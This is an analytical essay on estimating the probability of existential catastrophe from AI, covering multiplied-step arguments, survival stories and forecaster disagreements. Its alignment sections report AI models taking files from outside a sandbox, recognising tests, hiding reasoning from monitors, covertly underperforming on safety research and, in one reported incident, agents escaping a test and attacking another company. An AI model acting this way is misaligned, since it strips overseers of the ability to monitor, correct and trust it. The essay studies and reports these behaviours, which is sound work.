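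Trial and error depends on warnings like this one and on how people react to them. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models, though OpenAI had held back a more powerful one. The argument that AI is risky because alignment is unsolved therefore holds only if the first system able to take control will arrive before developers have learned enough from the failures of weaker ones. Fast progress makes this more believable, since a company that releases several models a year has little time to study each.

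### Alignment in late 2026

The most encouraging recent numbers come from an Anthropic test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model's actions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low.

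The same model wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases in a separate test by the institute. A hypothetical model might leave its sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios where it does not suspect a test and in none where it does. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of scenarios, it would leave in only 1.6 percent of them overall (0.04 × 0.39). That is lower than the rate Anthropic observed, so the rate in a test like this can drop sharply without any improvement in how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

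That calculation combines two different tests, and a model that considers a possibility may not believe it. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, had a rate of 3.3 percent although it voiced such suspicions less often, which suggests that better training accounts for at least part of the fall. But a 3.1 percent rate of misbehaviour in a test can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because a model that took a file it shouldn't have in one scenario in thirty might never do anything worse.

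Researchers would be less dependent on such tests if they could read a model's aims directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that takes a step towards this. One language model takes the long list of numbers that makes up another model's internal activity and describes it in words. A third model tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the first and third models when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the activity. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

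However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a convincing one may still mislead. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the Anthropic team working on such tools has shifted from trying to fully explain how models work to projects that can help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and his co-authors explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

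Lindsey also reports that an older method of oversight is getting weaker: reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which often lets developers catch problems. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that one of the company's models sometimes underperformed on safety research without saying so.

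Assessments of the whole field are mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published early that year, concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but that more models could tell tests from real use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their preparations. In its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, no company scored above a D for existential safety. Such low grades indicate very poor planning, but this would lead to disaster only if the problem is hard enough to need a plan.

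In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Both judgments can be right, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

### Is alignment easier than people feared?

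Some researchers think alignment is going better than early writers expected. Those writers worried that a powerful machine would take its instructions literally, and that nobody could write down everything people care about. Modern language models learn from human writing and usually understand what a person means, including much that the person leaves unsaid. When developers find unwanted behavior, they can often train it away, as the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent suggests. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) likewise reported fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than with the previous model. If each generation behaves better than the last and helps to align the next, alignment methods might keep pace with AI capabilities.

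The usual reply is that future systems may differ from present ones in ways that matter. People can still check most of what today's models do, but they won't be able to check a system far more capable than they are in the same way. A capable system would also understand what people want even if it had other aims. Recent evidence supports these concerns, because models are already reasoning less openly and recognising tests more often as they improve.

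AI may also speed up the building of dangerous systems more than the work of making them safe. METR found that models made the fastest progress on tasks with checkable answers and the least on work that needs judgment. Designing tests of AI was one of the tasks they did badly. Training a more capable model involves a lot of checkable work, while deciding whether it is trustworthy relies heavily on judgment, so safety work will get less help from AI if this difference persists.

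Neither side can settle the matter by testing present models, but a person can still estimate the chance that alignment methods like today's will carry over to AI far beyond human ability. Suppose that the risk given arrival is 0.2 percent if they do, and that the chance of arrival is 80 percent. The total then depends on how dangerous arrival would be if the methods failed to carry over:

| Chance that methods carry over | Total if risk otherwise is 2% | 10% | 50% |
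|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 20% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 8.1% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.2% |

An optimist who is 95 percent confident in present methods can keep the estimated risk of catastrophe below 1 percent while accepting a 10 percent risk if those methods fail. At 80 percent confidence, the optimist must also believe that failure would lead to catastrophe less than about 5.5 percent of the time. The successes of 2026 make it reasonable to expect that some methods will carry over, but it is hard to see how they could justify 95 percent confidence about systems nobody has built. The optimist would do better to argue that an alignment failure would usually fall well short of catastrophe, because people would notice it, limit the damage and change course.

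## Estimates built by multiplying steps

Whether people would notice and contain an alignment failure is one of many steps between today's AI and a catastrophe. Some writers estimate the risk by giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. The best-known example is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy. Bates later used its six steps for his simulated worlds.

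Carlsmith considers AI that seeks power over people because something is wrong with its objectives. He focuses on advanced, planning and strategically aware (APS) systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. His estimates cover the period to 2070, and each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true.

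| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
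| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach.

The two credences of 40 percent lower the total most. For the third premise, Carlsmith notes that developers only need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, though he thinks it would be very hard to build one that would never seek power under any circumstances. He also expects tests to expose many systems that would behave badly. For the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Failures on that scale could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, but a world that had allowed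 them would already be in serious trouble.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his total had risen above 10 percent. Small changes in his credences can cause such a rise, since raising both 40 percent credences to 56 percent doubles the total. He had already found that low values for every premise gave about 1 percent and high values about 40 percent, and that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood.

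He also calls the product a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, much as Ord and colleagues account for the chance that an argument is flawed. The product is therefore a lower bound on his own credence, like Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent", and does not set a floor.

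### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021, updated until 2023) collects twelve of the reviews. The table gives the reviewers' probabilities for three of the six premises and their overall probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Reviewer | APS systems possible | Safe ones much harder | Damage grows to disempowerment | Total |
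|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | – | far below 1% | below 0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
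| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 95% | – | over 77% |

Four of the twelve estimates are below 1 percent, and none is clearly above 90 percent. Soares's estimate is more than three million times that of Thorstad, who doubts that AI systems would generally seek power. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so their median estimate doesn't represent the views of any larger group.

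Small disagreements about the steps can produce a large disagreement about the total. Lifland's and Garfinkel's answers differ by at most a factor of five on each premise, but Lifland's total is 74 times Garfinkel's. As in Bates's survey, one low answer can outweigh several high ones. The anonymous engineer gives all three premises in the table higher probabilities than Carlsmith does, but reaches a total of only 2 percent because the engineer gives the trillion-dollar failures just a 10 percent chance.

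Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44 percent, well below his total of 65 percent. If both numbers refer to the same kind of catastrophe, he must think it has a 38 percent chance even when some premise is false (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.38 = 0.65). He therefore attributes a large part of the danger to routes that Carlsmith's premises omit.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the premises to 21 superforecasters. Their median answers were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 percent. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three, so they mainly disagreed with him about how much damage misaligned systems would do. Their median total was 1 percent. The six medians multiply to only 0.2 percent, but the median total need not equal the product of the medians.

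Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters a shorter set of questions. They gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6 percent chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these two steps gives 2.4 percent. The later deadline may explain the higher figure, but a higher figure is also what one would expect if long chains push estimates down.

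### The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith worried that adding premises tends to lower the final probability, because people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100 percent. To check for this, he reduced his argument to three premises, with credences of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admitted that this was a weak test, since he was used to thinking in terms of his original six. He also warned that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

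Yudkowsky had named the problem in *The multiple stage fallacy* in 2016. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2 percent chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to pass and given each a 50 percent chance. By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. On Silver's numbers, his chance of passing the last two was 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

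Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that lead to low estimates. People estimate the probability of each stage without assuming that all the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

The first mistake can be very large. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of five steps towards catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Considered separately, every step has a 50 percent chance, and the product is 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent. The correct answer is nearly ten times as high:

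0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295

Multiplying the steps gives 29.5 percent too, as long as each probability assumes the earlier steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered separately | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
| Given the earlier steps | 50% | 82% | 89% | 90% | 90% | 29.5% |

If the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, which makes the remaining steps much more likely. An earlier step can also make a later one less likely, for example if a trillion-dollar disaster frightens governments into action.

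Carlsmith's credences are conditional, so he avoids the mistake in principle. Yudkowsky replies that imagining a surprising event changes people's minds much less than seeing it happen. Someone who thinks a trillion-dollar AI disaster is unlikely may struggle to imagine how much one would change their view of the world.

Still, multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, and a low total isn't evidence of a fallacy. Arbital's more cautious account, *Multiple stage fallacy*, grants that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. He could have reached the same 2 percent by giving the last two stages a joint chance of 74 percent and the first four about 40 percent each. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's long chain of estimates about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied that his estimates were already conditional,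 and asked for more examples of the method before anyone called it a fallacy.

People also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when they should. Ten independent steps with a 90 percent chance each, for example, will all happen only about 35 percent of the time. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain this mistake. If later stages usually become more likely once earlier ones have happened, people may assume the same even when the steps are independent.

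### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four "survival stories":

- *Technical plateau*: the science is too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
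- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. "Destroyed" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not cover a future in which AI governs but leaves people free in their private lives. The probability covers the next few thousand years.

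Cappelen and colleagues argue that every story faces serious obstacles. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems in charge of factories and weapons could be dangerous. A ban would have to hold worldwide, although each country would gain by breaking it. AI systems and humans may compete for resources. As AI became more powerful, oversight would have to become almost perfectly reliable and stay that way for a very long time.

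They invent several characters to show how the total depends on these judgments. The middle columns give each story's chance of success if the earlier stories have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
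| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Another character, who gives every story between 5 and 25 percent, ends up between 32 and 81 percent. (The paper prints 24 percent as the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is 0.316.)

Cappelen and colleagues think the obstacles make the strong optimist's numbers inappropriate, and that the chance of destruction is at least about 5 percent. If the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, there is a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. Keeping the total risk below 5 percent then requires alignment and oversight to have at least a 75 percent combined chance of success.

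A bound on the total probability also implies an average probability for each factor. If each of the four stories has the same chance *f* of failing, the total is *f*⁴, so *f* is the fourth root of the total. For Carlsmith's six premises, it is the sixth root.

| Total | Average chance that each of the four stories fails | Average chance that each of the six premises is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.6% | 46.4% |
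| 5% | 47.3% | 60.7% |
| 50% | 84.1% | 89.1% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 99.1% |

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe below 1 percent must give each story, on average, at least a 68 percent chance of working if the earlier ones have failed. For an estimate above 95 percent, that average can be no more than 1.3 percent.

The second requirement looks far more extreme, but the stories may all fail for the same reason. If companies and governments are too careless to agree on a ban, they may also be too careless to align AI or oversee it. Soares expects this kind of incompetence, and for someone who shares his view, the later failures are close to certain once the first ones have happened. The technical plateau is harder for the near-certain pessimist to dismiss, because a plateau that lasts until 2100 is much harder to rule out than one that lasts for thousands of years.

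The same dependence is a problem for optimists. If alignment has failed, the systems that people must oversee are actively working against them, so a 68 percent chance that oversight succeeds is hard to justify. Optimists can instead rely more on an earlier story, alignment. With failure chances of 50, 80, 5 and 50 percent, the total is exactly 1 percent, but it is that low almost entirely because alignment is given a 95 percent chance of success.

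### What the critics said

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published several replies to the paper. Leonard Dung objects in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that there may be other ways to survive. For example, many superhuman systems might exist, most of them misaligned and beyond human control, and each might stop the others from taking over. None of the four stories quite describes that future. Adding a fifth story for "anything else" wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of possibilities they haven't thought of.

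Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk and arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, so people should use both. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong. This is a good way for a person to check their own beliefs, provided both estimates concern the same outcome and period. Carlsmith's 5 percent by 2070 and the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent over thousands of years can't be combined into a range.

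In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, and are happy to add a fifth story in which rival AI systems hold each other back. But they doubt they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, a list that may miss some reasons but covers most of the likely ones. The numbers mostly support them. A fifth story with a 20 percent chance of success would lower the moderate optimist's total from 6.25 to 5 percent. To bring it below 1 percent, the omitted stories would need a more than 84 percent chance of success after the other four had failed.

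In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues assume the most important step. They argue that AI systems will have goals that conflict with human goals and will find power useful. Svarc replies that countries also have conflicting goals and want power, but don't usually try to destroy one another. An AI system might want some power, but not so much that it would wipe out humanity to get it. Svarc also objects that Cappelen and colleagues cite a list of misbehaving AI systems as evidence against a training method, when half of the examples are older than the method.

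Cappelen and colleagues reply that they meant only to lower the probability of successful alignment, not to show that it was tiny. They add that countries are deterred by the damage their rivals could do, whereas humans may be unable to threaten a vastly more capable AI. They also cite newer tests in which models schemed against their overseers or pretended to accept new values. This is a fair defence of their modest claim, but Svarc is right that a conflict of goals alone doesn't make destruction likely. If a reader therefore gives alignment a 90 percent chance and keeps the other stories at 50 percent, the total falls to 1.25 percent. Slightly more optimism about the other stories would bring it below 1 percent.

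In another reply, Kate Vredenburgh argues that the model can also leave out some of the danger, because the accumulative catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes could happen without extremely powerful AI. Humanity would then have reached a technical plateau and been destroyed anyway. Cappelen and colleagues answer that, by their definition, AI weak enough to count as a plateau can't destroy humanity even over a long period. This answers the objection but makes a technical plateau harder to achieve, so anyone who accepts it should give that story a lower probability. Otherwise, the total is no longer a reliable upper bound.

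### When survival is the chain

In Carlsmith's argument, many things must go wrong before a catastrophe occurs. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thinks this may bias people towards low estimates. He would prefer to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares similarly objected that if you list everything humanity has to get right, survival becomes the outcome with a long chain of requirements.

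*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is one such list. It describes ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, mainly to answer people who ask how that could happen. A state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself might intend the killing, or nobody might. These five pathways cover every case, so humanity survives only if it prevents all of them.

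Suppose a reader gives humanity a 90 percent chance of preventing each pathway, assuming it has prevented the earlier ones. The chance of preventing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that nearly everyone dies. To get the risk below 1 percent, the reader needs an average of 99.8 percent per pathway. A reader who distrusts such confident numbers will arrive at a high estimate of the risk, while the same distrust may lead Carlsmith's readers to a low one.

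*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, by the forum writer TFD, describes this reverse error, in which small overestimates add up to a large one. If there are ten mutually exclusive routes to disaster and each really has a 1 percent chance, the total is 10 percent. A person who gives each route 5 percent, which still sounds low, gets 50 percent. TFD notes that people seldom write out such a sum. More often they just say that there are many ways for AI to go wrong, and let the listener overestimate the total.

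Someone whose probabilities are consistent would get the same answer however they set out the steps. Carlsmith rewrote his six premises as ways of avoiding catastrophe and got about a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. But he chose the new numbers to match the old ones, so this doesn't show what estimate a new reader would reach by starting with the reversed version.

### A neutral map

In *We made a map of the doom debate*, Sean Herrington describes how he and a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried in 2026 to build a framework that everyone could accept, including both LeCun and Yampolskiy. They required every part of it to be a mathematical truth, so that the calculation would be valid whatever a person believes. Their website repeatedly divides possible futures into two groups, then adds up the risk from each, weighted by its probability.

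The user chooses an event, such as existential catastrophe, and a period, such as 30 years. The first split is whether AI makes the event more likely. If it does, the next split is whether the danger comes mostly from one system or from several. If it comes from one, the next split is whether that system has an internal model of the danger. A missile-warning system that mistakenly started a nuclear war would have no such model. If the system does have one, the next split is whether it predicts that it will cause the danger.

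The map is most useful for finding where people disagree. In Herrington's example, one person puts the risk at 10 percent in worlds where the danger comes from several systems, and another puts it at 15 percent. If the first person accepted the second's figure, their overall probability would rise by 2.2 percentage points. The first person must therefore think such worlds are about 44 percent likely, since 5 points × 0.44 = 2.2. If they thought such worlds were very unlikely, accepting the second person's figure would hardly change their total.

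Several readers objected that the map leaves out the questions they consider most important, including how fast AI will improve, whether present alignment methods will keep working, and whether governments will agree on a ban. Some also thought it irrelevant whether an AI understands the danger it causes. Herrington replied that any shared structure will include parts that some people find meaningless and others find essential. The readers' objections are stronger, because the calculation is valid for any way of dividing up the future but only helps people who can judge the parts more reliably than the whole.

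Nor is there a neutral number to put into such a model. The website's reset button sets every value to 50 percent. Doing the same with the other models gives very different results:

| Model | Total if every answer is 50% |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | 1.6% |
| Four survival stories | 6.25% |
| Herrington's map, counting only worlds where AI raises the risk | 25% |
| Five pathways that humanity must prevent | 96.9% |

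These totals refer to somewhat different outcomes, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. Someone with no opinion who answers 50 percent to every question will get a total near the usual floor or above the usual ceiling, depending on whose questions they answer.

### What a bound requires

A model made of steps can turn limits on its parts into a limit on the total, but the limits on the parts must come from outside the model. When the model multiplies probabilities, an upper limit on one factor, such as the chance that advanced AI arrives, is enough to set a ceiling. A floor requires a justified minimum for every factor, because a single factor near zero brings the whole product near zero. When the model adds the probabilities of separate routes to catastrophe, a justified minimum for one route is enough to set a floor, but a ceiling requires upper limits on all of them.

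In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins (2025) considers eleven claims, any of which could save humanity from AI if true, and gets a 30.63 percent chance of doom by 2040. He then multiplies this by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters are sceptical, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments seem unworried, which gives 2.76 percent. He also sets a floor and a ceiling, saying that anyone below 1 percent or above 99 percent is overconfident.

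The three factors influence his answer more than the eleven claims do. Their product is 0.09, so, as a reader pointed out, his total could never have been above 9 percent. Robins calls them Bayes factors, which should multiply odds rather than probabilities, and multiplying odds gives 3.8 percent. With either method, a person who accepted his three factors but got less than about 10 percent from the eleven claims would end up below 1 percent. By his own adjustment, then, moderate optimism about the eleven claims is enough to produce a probability that he considers overconfident.

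Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave six answers that multiply to 0.4 percent, so a defender of a 1 percent floor has to argue that they are too low by a combined factor of about 2.5. One answer now looks much too low, because Garfinkel gave only a 30 percent chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, gave 25 percent. If a reader raises that answer to 95 percent because of progress in 2025 and 2026 and keeps all the others, Garfinkel's total becomes 1.3 percent and Aschenbrenner's becomes 2.0 percent. The two lowest totals would hardly change, because those reviewers already thought such systems likely. Their totals are tiny because they think the systems would be safe or that people would keep control, and a defender of the floor has to show that they are wrong about that.

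## The case for a probability far below one percent

A defender of a 1 percent floor has to show that everyone who gives a lower probability has made a mistake. That is easy to believe of people who have never looked at the arguments, but some people have studied them for weeks or years and still give a figure well under 1 percent.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why. In its tournament the year before, Karger and colleagues reported, months of discussion had barely changed the forecasts of either specialists or superforecasters. This time the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds.

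### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of eleven people. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the probability of extinction by AI this century below 1 percent in the tournament and had given good reasons. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the probability above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some members of this group.

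Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued in an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed their change to how governments and the public had reacted to the newly released GPT-4. The highest final estimate among the sceptics was 2 percent, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4 percent.

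Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since in a survey after the project each side could list most of the other's best arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's views left out the first claim on that group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics' favourite argument is the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

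### A low figure for a narrow outcome

The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a period of at least a million years in which the population stays below one million or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left a few million people alive in a booming economy would not count. One AI safety researcher objected that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI.

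The gap between the groups shrinks as the outcome gets broader and the period longer:

| Outcome | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of several very bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of those outcomes within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

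The "very bad outcomes" include extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

The second row shows that the typical sceptic in this study is below a 1 percent floor on existential catastrophe but not below one on mass death. An event that kills 60 percent of people within five years is a mass-death catastrophe, so a sceptic who gives it 1 percent must give mass-death catastrophe at least 1 percent. Several sceptics also disliked the label, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

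### Where the sceptics' confidence lies

These sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive. Their median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90 percent, slightly above the concerned group's 88 percent. Someone who held both of the sceptics' median estimates, 0.12 percent for catastrophe and 90 percent for powerful AI, would put the risk given powerful AI at no more than 0.0012/0.9, or about 1 in 750.

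The sceptics thought the risk was so low partly because AI would take a long time to master the last few tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars, and because robots would lag behind software. They also thought companies and governments might choose not to use powerful AI widely, which the median sceptic considered 20 percent likely. When the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant.

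Many sceptics accepted that an AI could have dangerous goals but saw no reason to think such goals especially likely. They argued that deception and violence would usually make a system perform worse. Above all, they thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places, before 2100.

The low estimate depends heavily on that last reason. One sceptic put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15 percent, and thought some of the others would find this high. If there is a 70 percent chance that powerful AI arrives and comes into wide use by 2100, and a 15 percent chance that it then seeks extinction, an overall estimate of 0.12 percent implies that such an AI would succeed by 2100 only about 1.1 percent of the time, which requires a lot of confidence that humanity could survive a determined and very capable opponent.

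The sceptics defended this confidence mainly with the general rule that the world usually changes slowly and long theoretical arguments about the future are usually wrong. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, and the concerned group to the claim that humans would survive alongside something much smarter. Participants on both sides also called their own forecasts speculative. Someone who expects slow change by default has reason to stay close to that expectation when the arguments are uncertain.

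A reader of the institute's summary thought the concerned side should worry more about its failure to persuade. If an argument can't persuade intelligent people who have good forecasting records and little to lose by changing their minds, it is probably not strong enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. This objection has some merit, but the institute chose these eleven people partly because the arguments had already failed to persuade them, so their resistance is weaker evidence than the resistance of eleven randomly chosen superforecasters would be.

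### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly events by 2030 that might change someone's estimate, and made forecasts on a few dozen of them. The table gives each group's median probability that an event would happen, and its median estimate of existential catastrophe if it did.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
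|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament gives extinction by AI at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
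| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

Learning whether AI could copy itself and evade shutdown would do the most to bring the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that it would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Each group also cared more about whether people like themselves changed their minds. If the named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6 percent, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs.

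*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with eight superforecasters. For them, the most informative event about the risk of extinction was AI causing large numbers of deaths while society responded ineffectually. On the study's measure, it was more than 20 times as informative as the success of a project to align superintelligent AI. But many worried people don't expect mass deaths before a takeover either, so the absence of such deaths so far is only weak evidence that they are wrong.

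### The cruxes in December 2026

Most of the questions run until 2030, but events have already settled or nearly settled some of them. AI's 2026 results on long-standing open problems surely count as solving novel mathematical problems. In 2023 the median sceptic gave this a 20 percent chance and expected it to make almost no difference to the risk.

The question about disabling a power-seeking AI may be close to a positive answer. Qualifying behaviour includes hacking without instructions and getting around developers' restrictions. OpenAI's agents did both when they escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It is less clear whether OpenAI's response counts as an attempt to disable the system. The escape is also relevant to the question about copying and evading shutdown, but one incident is not a finding that AI has all three abilities the question covers.

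The alignment researchers do not appear to have become much less worried. Neel Nanda, one of the five, gave a 9 percent probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. In 2026, he put the probability of extinction by AI at 10 percent or more.

Any one of these developments would leave the median sceptic at 0.2 percent or less. The institute didn't ask how several together would change the estimate. Three independent surprises that each doubled the odds would take a person from 0.12 percent to almost 1 percent, though surprises about AI are unlikely to be independent. People are also poor at predicting how they will react. Concerned participants mostly said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but a few later lowered their estimates substantially because politicians had started to pay attention.

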